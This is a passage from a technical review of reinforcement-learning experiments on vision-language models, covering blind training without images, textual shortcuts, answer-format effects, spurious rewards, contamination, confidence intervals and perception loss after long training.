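Ye and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, with a reward that depended only on the answer. Each step used 512 problems, so each problem came up about 40 times. The runs differed only in what came with the question: the real diagram, a caption of it, a uniform gray canvas, or nothing. An untrained copy of the 3B model generated the captions without being given the questions. The researchers ran each condition with three different random seeds and tested all the trained models on the same 601 problems. The table gives average gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

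| Training input | Gain, real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, gray test images | Gain, no test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained accuracy) | 17.5% | – | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagram | +23.8 | 1 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | 0.72 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | 0.57 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 0.52 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Differences between seeds do not explain the ranking, since the weakest real-image run scored 39.8%, above the best caption run at 36.1% and the best blind run at 32.5%. The diagrams therefore contributed to training, adding 11.3 points compared with gray canvases.

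Without test images, no condition gained as much as 5 points. Blind training helped almost only when the model was given a diagram at test time. Ye and colleagues also replaced the test diagrams with captions, and the untrained model scored 21.0%. The models trained on gray canvases gained 5.7 points on average, those trained with no image 7.1, and those trained on real diagrams 10.3. So some of the benefit also appears when the model gets information from the diagram as text.

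Zhang and colleagues trained the same 3B model on Geometry3K and tested it on four other mathematics benchmarks. They used the three kinds of damaged training data already described: blank images, random images, and real images with the question and its conditions deleted.

| Training on Geometry3K | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.19 | 34.82 | 51.40 | 54.48 | 39.72 |
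| Normal | 22.73 | 37.72 | 58.40 | 60.11 | 44.74 |
| Blank images | 20.95 | 35.10 | 56.40 | 56.55 | 42.25 |
| Random images | 20.86 | 35.76 | 58.00 | 55.17 | 42.45 |
| Text deleted | 19.97 | 35.53 | 58.50 | 55.34 | 42.34 |

On average, training on damaged data produced 50 to 54% of the normal gain, close to what Ye and colleagues found with gray canvases, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. Training on random images raised the MathVista score by 6.6 points, compared with 7.0 for normal training, but raised the We-Math score by only 0.7, compared with 5.6. Zhang and colleagues give one score per condition, without uncertainty intervals, so the differences of 0.2 points or less between the three damaged versions can't be distinguished from noise.

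They expected the version with deleted text to do better than the other two, because the diagrams still contain some of the deleted information. It did not, which they take as a sign that the usual training makes poor use of visual information. But their deletion procedure sometimes left only a general instruction to answer step by step. If the diagram did not show what to solve for, the problem had no answer, so the comparison doesn't reliably test learning from images.

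The blind share also depends on the training questions. On MMR1-V0, a collection of 7,000 varied mathematics problems with pictures, normal training raised the four-benchmark average by 8.5 points and blind training raised it by 7.1, a share of 0.83. On CLEVR, an older dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the gains were 3.5 and 2.5 points, and both versions reached 58.2% on MathVista. Memorized geometry templates cannot explain why blind training on CLEVR helps with mathematics. The model learns no geometry from a question about the colour of a cylinder, and without the picture it does not learn to recognize cylinders either.

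### Physics problems that need their pictures

Xiang and colleagues tried to choose training questions that no model could answer without the images. From a pool of about 38,000 questions, they used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics questions that require their images. The normal and blind Qwen3-VL-4B runs described earlier used these questions, a close relative of GRPO, and four responses per question.

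On SeePhys Pro, blind training produced larger gains than normal training. At Level 1, where the text contains all the information, the gains were 11.0 points with blind training and 8.4 with normal training, a blind share of 1.3. At Level 4, where the whole problem is a single image, they were 6.6 and 4.4 points, a blind share of 1.5.

The accuracy gap between Level 1 and Level 4 widened after both normal and blind training, but mostly because the starting scores were low, as explained earlier. The ratio of Level 4 to Level 1 accuracy fell by only 0.06 after normal training and 0.03 after blind training.

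Even these small differences may be noise. On the benchmark's main test split of 800 problems, the untrained scores correspond to about 79 correct answers at Level 1 and 51 at Level 4. Five fewer correct answers at Level 4 would lower the ratio of Level 4 to Level 1 accuracy by 0.06, as much as normal training did. Blind training roughly doubled accuracy at both levels, so the relative improvement appears to be about the same in both formats.

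The blind run trained on typed questions with black pictures, but at Level 4 the problem statement is handwritten inside the image. The model therefore had to read the text in the image before it could use anything it had learned about the wording of physics problems.

Xiang and colleagues found that normal training was clearly better than blind training for the 4B model on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. When they trained on 22,000 mathematics questions that GPT-5-mini had selected in the same way, blind training often came close to normal training, and in several settings matched or slightly exceeded it.

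### Unanswerable one at a time, learnable in bulk

A model can still learn something from a question that is impossible to answer without its picture if the training set contains many similar questions.

Suppose a line crosses two parallel lines, angle 1 is 35°, and the problem asks for angle 2. The answer must be either 35° or 145°, but nobody can tell which without the figure. A model that guesses any angle will rarely be right, while one that answers with either the given angle or 180° minus that angle will be right about half the time, and more often if textbook authors prefer one arrangement.

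Xiang and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a single question needs its image from what a model can learn from the whole collection. A filter that checks each question individually cannot remove patterns that appear only across thousands of questions, such as common answers, typical ranges of values, or formulas that usually go with certain phrases.

A model trained with an accuracy reward can learn such patterns even when most of its responses are wrong. Guesses that follow a real pattern are correct more often, so they become more common over many prompts. In the example, a rewarded response may contain a correct rule about parallel lines, a correct subtraction and a lucky choice between two arrangements, and the update reinforces all three. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that most responses that invent the missing picture are wrong, so training ignores or discourages them,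 but some of the few correct ones contain sound reasoning about the text.

Asadi and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model learning a great deal without images, although they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained a text-only 3B language model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading commercial model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers in pretraining. Asadi and colleagues attribute its success to hidden cues in the questions and to the structure of the benchmark.

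Geometry3K seems to contain much less of this kind of information, because blind-trained models gained almost nothing on it when the test was also blind. Results on ViRL39K, a broader collection of visual questions, are closer to the X-ray case. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on 23,542 ViRL39K questions and tested it on 4,239 others. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points with real images in both training and testing, and by 14.9 points with gray canvases in both. The gray-canvas gain on Geometry3K was 1.4 points.

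Shortcuts may not explain all of this. Some ViRL39K questions may include all the necessary information in the text, so a model could legitimately answer them without the picture. Results from two models that Ye and colleagues did not train also suggest this. On the free-form questions, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B kept 49%.

### Deleting the text as well

If the gain from blind training comes from the text of the questions, deleting that text should remove the gain. Xiang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL-4B on black images while deleting more and more of the training text. They kept the images in the test questions. The table shows each run's highest gain on two mathematics benchmarks.

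| Share of training text deleted | Blind gain on MathVerse | Blind gain on MMK12 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 26.6 points | about 19.0 points |
| 100% | nearly zero | under 1 point |

The physics results were noisier, but with all the text deleted the gains on PhysReason and SeePhys Pro were also close to zero. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the remaining language is the main source of the blind gains. The experiment shows that neither optimization alone nor some side effect of black images raises the scores. The team also varied the share of black training images from 10% to 90%. The early gains stayed positive and showed no steady trend, which is further evidence against a special effect of black images.

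The deletion result is weaker evidence for shortcuts. A problem with no words leaves the model nothing to guess from or reason about. Correct answers also become rare, so the accuracy reward provides hardly any signal. Both explanations of the blind gains therefore predict a gain near zero at 100% deletion.

With the image gone and a quarter of the text deleted, many problems must have lost a number or condition needed for the calculation, yet the gain was still large. This suggests that the model did not need complete problems to improve. Loose cues such as the type of question and the usual range of answers would survive these deletions better than a full chain of reasoning would. Xiang and colleagues also deleted single parts of the questions, such as numbers or answer options, and the effects differed between mathematics and physics.

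### Textual shortcuts or general problem solving?

Zhang and colleagues favour the view that blind training improves general reasoning. Xiang and colleagues emphasize textual cues and regularities in the dataset, but they also list "generic reasoning practice" among the causes. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, state the shortcut view most strongly. They call models trained with accuracy rewards "blind reasoners", because their 7B model lost less than four points on average without test images. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the same base model, trained on other data, lost 36.6 points on MathVista when the images were blank. The model that Gao and colleagues trained lost 0.7 points, so the "blind reasoners" claim is hard to generalize.

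On Geometry3K, the model trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points when tested with real images but only 1.4 when tested with gray ones. If it had learned only textual shortcuts, the two gains should have been similar. The difference would be expected if the model got better at calculating with values it reads from the diagram.

Zhang and colleagues' results on four benchmarks are more mixed. Their 3B model trained on blank images gained an average of 2.5 points when tested with real images and 1.6 when tested with blank ones. On MathVista, the gain fell from 5.0 points with real test images to 0.4 with blank ones. On We-Math, the gain was larger with blank test images, at 4.1 points compared with 2.1. Better use of the text alone could therefore explain the We-Math result but not the MathVista result.

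Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on a different comparison. On blank test images, the model trained on blank images averaged 25.45% and the normally trained model 26.12%. They argue that a model that had learned to exploit invented pictures should have done better than the normal one. But both models saw the same question text during training, so normal training could have taught the same textual shortcuts and led to similar scores.

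The counterfactual pairs of Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence against a purely textual explanation, because textual shortcuts cannot solve them. On plots where an arrow marks the point, the untrained 3B model solved 32.0% of the pairs. Geometry training with real images raised this by 14.3 percentage points, training with gray canvases by 13.8, and training with no image by 10.8. So training without pictures made the model better at reading marked values from pictures, almost as much as training with real images did. But the improvement was narrow, since the models trained on gray canvases solved 2.8 percentage points fewer pairs than the untrained model when the question only named the point.

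The same thing happened after training on ViRL39K. On twenty-point plots, when the question gave only a relation, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 33.0% with real training images, 31.8% with no images and 31.5% with gray canvases. Guessing cannot explain this, since the untrained model scored only 5.5% on gray test canvases. But the models did not get better at naming the point that fits the relation, which they did 63.0% of the time before training and between 61.0% and 63.8% after.

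Experiments with text-only training also support the general explanation. The problems are complete without a picture, so the model doesn't have to guess what is missing. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), who did not run the blank-image experiments, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40,000 mathematics problems without images. Its average on five image benchmarks rose from 36.12% to 39.35%. Training on 65,000 questions with images brought it to 38.71%.

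Text training was better on the competition problems of OlympiadBench (15.6% compared with 11.8%), while image training was better on MMStar (58.8% compared with 55.2%) and MathVista, both of which test more general visual abilities. *Magistral* (2025) describes a similar effect in larger models. After reinforcement learning on text alone, scores on the image benchmark MMMU rose by 5 points, with the largest improvements on scientific questions that require textual reasoning.

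Other results weaken the explanation that training on visual questions mainly improves general reasoning. Such an improvement should also raise scores on text problems, but in *LMM-R1*, training with images lowered the average on two text benchmarks from 46.85% to 44.54%. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) also reports lower scores on two sets of text mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on image questions.

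Both results come from models trained with real images, so they don't directly test blind training. Level 1 of SeePhys Pro is a direct test because its problems are entirely in text, and blind training added 11 points there. But the training and test problems came from the same pool of sources, so familiarity with common problem types may explain part of that gain.

Skills learned from text do not always carry over to images. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models that were trained to find positions on a grid in text and then tested on the same task with pictures. Reinforcement learning on the text version improved performance on the picture version by only 6.2% for the 3B model and 5.2% for the 7B model.

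How much carries over may depend on what the model can already do. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on written descriptions containing the same information. Reinforcement learning with images improved both modestly when the model had no earlier training on text reasoning. When the model had already received strong training on text reasoning, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception.

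The evidence favours different explanations for different datasets. On chest X-rays, and probably on much of ViRL39K, models can learn a lot that works without a picture. On Geometry3K, most of the blind gain requires a picture at test, so textual shortcuts cannot be the main cause. The explanations also overlap. In the parallel-lines example, a model that knows the answer must be 35° or 145° can use this as a shortcut when the figure is missing and as a step in the correct solution when it is present.

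Neither explanation fits the marked plots very well. Reading the value of a point next to an arrow takes little reasoning, and the wording of the question contains no clue to the answer. In the tests with relations, the models could write at most 32 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning, so a model might score higher just by having learned to state its answer promptly.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) offers an explanation of this kind for supervised training. Its models did better when a round of training without images came before the usual round with them. According to the paper, the model learns the expected form of an answer in the blind round, so the later round can be used mainly to improve vision. The paper still advises against making this standard practice, because a model should detect when an image is missing instead of learning to answer as if it were there.

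## How much of a gain is only format, noise or earlier exposure?

A model can score higher just by learning to state its answer promptly, without getting better at seeing, reasoning or guessing. Scores can also rise because training brings out an ability the model already had, because the test questions were in the pretraining data, or by chance.

### Answers the parser can find

An untrained model can solve a problem and still score zero if it gives the result in the middle of a paragraph, where the parser that extracts the final answer may miss it. The same solution earns full marks if the answer is in tags.

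Ye and colleagues checked how far this explains their geometry results. The parser found an answer in the untrained 3B model's responses to 497 of the 601 test questions. On those 497, accuracy was 21.1% before training, and training with real images raised it by 20.0 points. Blind training raised it by 10.7 points with no image and 10.1 with gray canvases, or 54% and 51% of the real-image gain. The 95% intervals for these shares are wide (40 to 66% and 36 to 64%), but blind training clearly helped even where the model already gave readable answers.

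The untrained model gave no readable answer to the other 104 questions, so it scored zero on them. The published figures imply that training with real images raised its accuracy on these questions to about 42%, much the same as on the rest of the test. A sixth of the questions therefore supplied almost a third of the gain. If the untrained model had given readable answers and matched its 21.1% accuracy on the rest of the test, it would have got 22 more questions right, adding 3.7 points to its score. Format alone would then account for about a sixth of the real-image gain and 30% of the gray-canvas gain. This is a rough estimate, and Ye and colleagues warn that their split does not measure how much of any gain is due to format.

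Xiang and colleagues used a different control. They counted only the gains that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made after its format reward had passed 90%:

| Benchmark | Normal training | Blind training |
|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (school mathematics with pictures) | +21.2 | +19.1 |
| MathVerse | +9.6 | +3.9 |

If a tenth of the test responses were still badly formatted at that point, fixing them could add at most ten points, even if every one contained a correct answer. Format therefore cannot explain the MMK12 gains, but it could explain the whole blind gain on MathVerse.

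A poor test of the untrained model also inflates the apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized evaluations of the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

### Abilities the model already had

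The most striking evidence that training can bring out existing abilities comes from text models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that carried little or no information about the correct answer. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

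| What the reward paid for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching an incorrect label | +24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | +21.4 |
| Format only | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, even though they contain no information about which solutions are right. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping in GRPO, which can amplify behaviors learned in pretraining. One such behavior was reasoning by writing code without running it, which rose from 65% to over 90% of responses.

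Clipping can have this effect because it constrains likely and unlikely tokens differently. With a margin ε of 0.2, clipping sets in once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by a fifth, because no probability exceeds 1, so clipping never stops an upward push on it but does stop a downward push at 0.72. For a token with probability 0.02, clipping stops both, at 0.024 and 0.016. Random pushes therefore don't quite cancel out, and the imbalance favours what the model was already likely to write.

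The same rewards often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing training methods on several model families. This is relevant here because most of the visual experiments use Qwen models.

Later work disputes the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternatives. One is that the model had seen the test problems before. The other is that the strength of the starting model matters most, since the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and some non-Qwen models also improve. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is.

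The prompt also affects what random rewards bring out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Blind training on visual questions gives a model much more information, because the questions are real and the reward tracks correct answers. Some of the blind gain could therefore come from existing abilities that the questions bring out.

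These experiments all used text models. The closest multimodal counterpart is *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with different shares of wrong labels. In ScreenSpot, a model has to point to an item on a computer screen, and in Pets37 it has to identify an animal's breed. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in text.

| Model and task | Untrained | All labels wrong | All labels right |
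|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScreenSpot | 70.6% | 71.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ScreenSpot | 37.2% | 37.4% | 75.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B, ScreenSpot | 48.6% | 49.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Pets37 | 59.2% | 54.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (text only), GSM8K | 77.2% | 80.4% | 81.4% |

Training with wrong labels produced most of the gain on the text task but almost none on ScreenSpot, and it lowered accuracy on Pets37. A smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, did gain 5.8 points on ScreenSpot with wrong labels, but only 1.2 in another run with four responses per prompt instead of eight.

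The contrast between text and images is less certain than it appears. The text test had 500 questions, so the gains of 3.2 and 4.2 points amount to 16 and 21 answers. Training with half the labels wrong gave 78.6% accuracy, lower than training with all of them wrong, which suggests that the results are quite noisy.

Wrong labels are also a weaker test of the idea than random rewards. If every response to a prompt gives the true answer, a wrong label scores them all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas random rewards would still change the model. Xu and colleagues also tried random rewards on ScreenSpot, and ordinary training did better once a small share of the labels was correct. Ordinary training reached only 72.0% with a fifth of the labels correct, so random rewards probably added little. Neither visual task involves mathematical reasoning from a diagram, so the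 results may not apply to Geometry3K.

### Solving more problems, or the same ones more reliably

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

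pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average accuracy is 16%, but with 256 attempts it would almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its accuracy has risen to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. In one text experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. For visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and found the same pattern on MathVista and MathVision. They conclude that training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already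 find.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. A model that guesses correctly once in fifty attempts on average has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 128. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from the visual tests and read responses to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For seven of the eight visual problems they checked, both the untrained and the trained model had written at least one correct chain of reasoning. This makes pure guessing less likely, but eight problems are too few to rule it out.

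*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a way past this limit for text models. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's ability, gives teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that learning from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns. It doesn't show that an accuracy reward alone can add them.

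Greater reliability is useful because users usually ask for only one answer. But if training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, it may work without images. That would fit the puzzling result on marked coordinate plots, where blind training improved a model that could already solve about a third of the pairs.

### Questions the model may have seen before

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's pretraining data. Later training may then improve the model's recall of memorized answers, which raises the score without making the model better at new problems.

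The random-reward results on MATH-500 may partly reflect earlier exposure to the problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the text of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen2.5-Math's developers had acknowledged possible contamination of the MATH dataset.

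Geometry3K dates from 2021, so the Qwen models may have seen it too. If they recalled answers from the wording of the questions, they would not need the diagrams. But Ye and colleagues' models scored only about 11% without images, even after training, so recall from wording can explain little of the gain. Recall triggered by a familiar diagram is harder to rule out, because removing the image would prevent both this recall and genuine reading of the diagram. Testing for this kind of recall requires newly drawn diagrams.

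Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on part of MMBench-GUI L2, a screen-reading benchmark that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark rose from 45.0% to 55.0% with correct labels and to 47.0% with wrong ones. Correct labels can therefore produce a large gain in visual accuracy on questions the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

### How uncertain is a three-point gain?

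Suppose a model answers 240 of 600 questions correctly before training and 258 after. Its accuracy has risen from 40% to 43%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.40 × 0.60/600 + 0.43 × 0.57/600) = 0.028

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points. The gain could easily be chance.

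Usually both models answer the same questions, and a paired interval uses this. Only the answers that change between right and wrong matter. If b answers change from wrong to right, c change from right to wrong, and n is the number of questions, then

gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The same three-point gain can be convincing or not, depending on how many answers changed:

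| Comparison | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | 95% interval in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | – | – | −2.6 to +8.6 |
| Paired, few changes | 30 | 12 | +0.9 to +5.1 |
| Paired, many changes | 78 | 60 | −0.8 to +6.8 |

With a net gain of 18 answers, the interval excludes zero only if fewer than about 85 answers changed. More answers than that changed in a long training run by Ye and colleagues, where 137 of 601 differed between steps 100 and 400. The net gain was three answers, with a paired interval of about −3.3 to +4.3 points.

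These intervals describe uncertainty about the questions, with the trained models held fixed. A second training run with a different random seed would produce a different model. Ye and colleagues' three real-image runs on Geometry3K scored 42.3%, 41.9% and 39.8%, so changing the seed alone could shift the result by 2.5 points, or 15 questions. For uncertainty across seeds, they use

mean ± t × SD/√m

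where SD is the standard deviation of the results and m is the number of seeds. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three seeds and 3.18 for four, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Applied to the three runs above, the formula gives a gain of about 24 points, plus or minus 3.4. A gain that large is secure, but a three-point gain with the same spread would not be distinguishable from zero.

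Scores also vary with the choice of test questions. The untrained 7B model solved 76.8% of Ye and colleagues' 600 pairs about a named point and 72.8% of another 600 pairs that they generated in the same way, a difference within the range expected by chance.

### When can one say that nothing changed?

An interval that includes zero does not show that training had no effect. The unpaired interval above, for example, also includes a gain of eight points. To support a claim of "no change", researchers have to decide how large a change would matter and then show that the data rule out changes of that size.

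For questions that only name a point, Ye and colleagues tested whether the true change was within five percentage points of zero. They tested two hypotheses, that the change was −5 points or lower and that it was +5 points or higher. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The 3B model gained 1.8 points from real-image training, with a 90% interval from −0.3 to +4.0, so the result passed.

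The conclusion depends on the width of the band. The same result would have failed the test with a three-point band, so training may still have produced a small improvement. Ye and colleagues fixed the band before their pilot training, so they could not have widened it to fit the result, but they chose the test procedure later.

### A short protocol

1. **Use the same prompt and parser before and after training.** Report how many answers the parser could not read each time, and include an untrained baseline with worked examples in the prompt. A flexible parser helps. Xiang and colleagues use fixed matching rules first and then pass unclear cases to a language model, which decides only whether the answer is equivalent to the reference.
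2. **Train with several seeds.** Three is a bare minimum, and small gains need more. Choose the checkpoint in advance instead of picking the best one afterwards.
3. **Report paired intervals.** Give the number of answers that changed in each direction, and show the variation between seeds separately. For a claim of "no change", set the equivalence band before training.
4. **Finish with a fresh test set.** Create or collect it after fixing the method and the criteria for success. Ye and colleagues set their numerical criteria first and then generated 450 new coordinate scenes that they had used for neither training nor development.

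## Can training on real images still weaken a model's use of them?

In the 100-step experiments on geometry problems, training with real images barely changed how well the 3B model could locate a named point in a plot. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model four times as long, it located points less accurately than before training, although its geometry score was still far above its starting level.

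### Four hundred steps of geometry

Ye and colleagues ran the long experiment twice with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained the model on Geometry3K with the real diagrams, giving half a point for a correct answer and half for the right format. Training updated both the image encoder and the language model. The table shows accuracy on the geometry test and pair accuracy on the 600 pairs of coordinate plots with questions about a named point.

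| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 150 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

At step 400, the two runs solved 29 and 25 fewer pairs than the untrained model. The 95% intervals for these losses are 1.7 to 8.2 points and 0.5 to 7.8 points, so the second only narrowly excludes zero. Between steps 100 and 400, the runs lost 7.0 and 5.2 points.

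The decline came late. At step 200, when both runs had their best geometry scores, their scores on named points were within one point of the untrained model's. Both runs then got worse on both measures, with geometry falling 4.7 and 4.3 points by step 400. Keeping the checkpoint with the best geometry score would have avoided most of the loss. Comparing only the final and untrained models' geometry scores would have missed the decline, because the final scores were still 26 to 28 points higher.

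The long runs differed from the 100-step runs in their length, trainable encoder, unfiltered problem set and reward, so Ye and colleagues do not attribute the loss to any single cause. The checkpoints narrow down the cause a little. At step 100, the long runs had gained 2.2 and 1.0 points on named points, close to the 1.8 points that the earlier runs gained with a frozen encoder. The other three changes had therefore done no visible harm by then, and the loss appeared only with further training. Testing whether it would also appear with a frozen encoder would require a 400-step run with one.

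Ye and colleagues split these runs into segments, which may also have contributed. In their other segmented runs, each restart replaced the reference copy in the KL term with the current model. If the same happened here, the term only discouraged drift since the last restart and did little to keep the model near its original state.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in a 7B model. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems, and its score on a perception task fell by 7%, dropping below the untrained model's after 100 iterations. They also compared published reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using six benchmarks that involve little reasoning, such as reading text in images and judging photographs. The reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL generally did worse than their starting models. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers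 had mixed several kinds of reward and task, scored close to its starting model.

Xiao and colleagues checked perception on 50 MathVista problems and found no significant change after training on Geometry3K with accuracy and format rewards, according to Ye and colleagues. A loss of five points would be hard to detect with only 50 problems.

### Three runs, the same mistakes

A small net change can hide larger losses and gains on individual questions. Ye and colleagues examined these losses and gains in the three 100-step runs that trained the 3B model on gray canvases. The untrained model solved 283 pairs under the scoring rules of this analysis. The three trained models failed 51, 49 and 45 of those pairs, and each solved 22 to 24 pairs that the untrained model had not.

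The three runs lost largely the same pairs. Of the 59 pairs that at least one run lost, all three lost 39, an overlap of 0.661. If each run had lost its pairs at random, the average overlap would have been 0.011, or about one shared pair.

In 40 cases all three runs misread the same plot, and in 39 of them they also gave the same wrong number. The most common was 1, which they gave 14 times, always when the correct answer was −1. Either dropping the minus sign or reading one tick mark too far on an axis that skips zero would explain these errors. For 29 of the 39 answers, at least one run trained on real diagrams made the same mistake, so blank training images cannot be the cause.

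The chance figure of 0.011 assumes that every pair is equally easy to lose. This is unlikely because the untrained model was probably close to a wrong answer on some plots. All the runs started from that model, so a small change in any direction could have led them to the same second choice. The overlap shows that certain plots were vulnerable, but not that training taught a particular false rule.

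### A penalty for ignoring the order of a video

The coordinate tests show that a visual skill can decline, but they were too widely spaced to show how reliance on a shortcut develops from step to step. Xu (2026) measured this much more closely in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* Xu argues that "reward strength", meaning the weight of an added penalty, controls whether a visual shortcut forms and whether it can be reversed. The weight of the accuracy reward stays fixed.

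Xu trained one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to answer questions about videos, with the image encoder frozen. A correct answer earned 0.9 and the right format 0.1. For each video, the model also answered after the frames had been put in random order. If the answer was correct and stayed the same, the reward fell by λ:

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if the format is right, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and does not change when the frames are shuffled. Each is otherwise 0. Xu tried λ = 0, 1 and 2.

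The test used 640 five-option questions from a different dataset, all about the order of actions and events. Its main measure was the share of answers that stayed the same after the frames were shuffled. A high share suggests that the model ignores the order of events, although it may still use what the individual frames show.

Without the penalty, this share stayed at 75 to 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% by about step 24. A second run with another random seed followed almost the same path. The model had ignored frame order on most questions from the beginning.

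With λ = 1, the share rose to about 89% and fell to 67% later in the 150-step run. With λ = 2, it fell earlier and settled at about 48%, with larger swings. Xu concludes that a moderate penalty lets the shortcut form and then reverses it, while a strong one suppresses it early.

The reward formula suggests a less favourable reading. With λ = 1, a correct answer that is unchanged by shuffling gets a reward of 0, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. Suppose four of five responses are correct and unchanged by shuffling, and the fifth is wrong but in the right format. GRPO gives the wrong response an advantage of +2 and each correct one −0.5, so the update pushes the model towards the wrong response. Wrong answers in the right format get the higher reward whenever λ is above 0.9, as it was for both penalties Xu tried.

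The published averages make it possible to work out how the answers changed:

| λ | Correct, same after shuffling | Correct, changed | Wrong, same after shuffling | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

The penalty was meant to increase the share of answers in the second group, which are correct and depend on the order of the frames, and that share rose from 4% to 17%. But the share of answers that were wrong and also changed after shuffling rose from 5% to 35%, and overall accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as accuracy that had come from the shortcut. The table suggests that much of the apparent reversal came from less stable answers, not from closer attention to the video.

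Xu also tested whether timing matters by adding the penalty (λ = 1) to checkpoints from the unpenalized run and training for 50 more steps. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the rise, but ended at 74–78% when it began during the rise and 78–88% when it began afterwards. An early penalty therefore worked better over 50 steps, but a late one might only need more time, since the model trained with λ = 1 from the start also reached 89% before improving.

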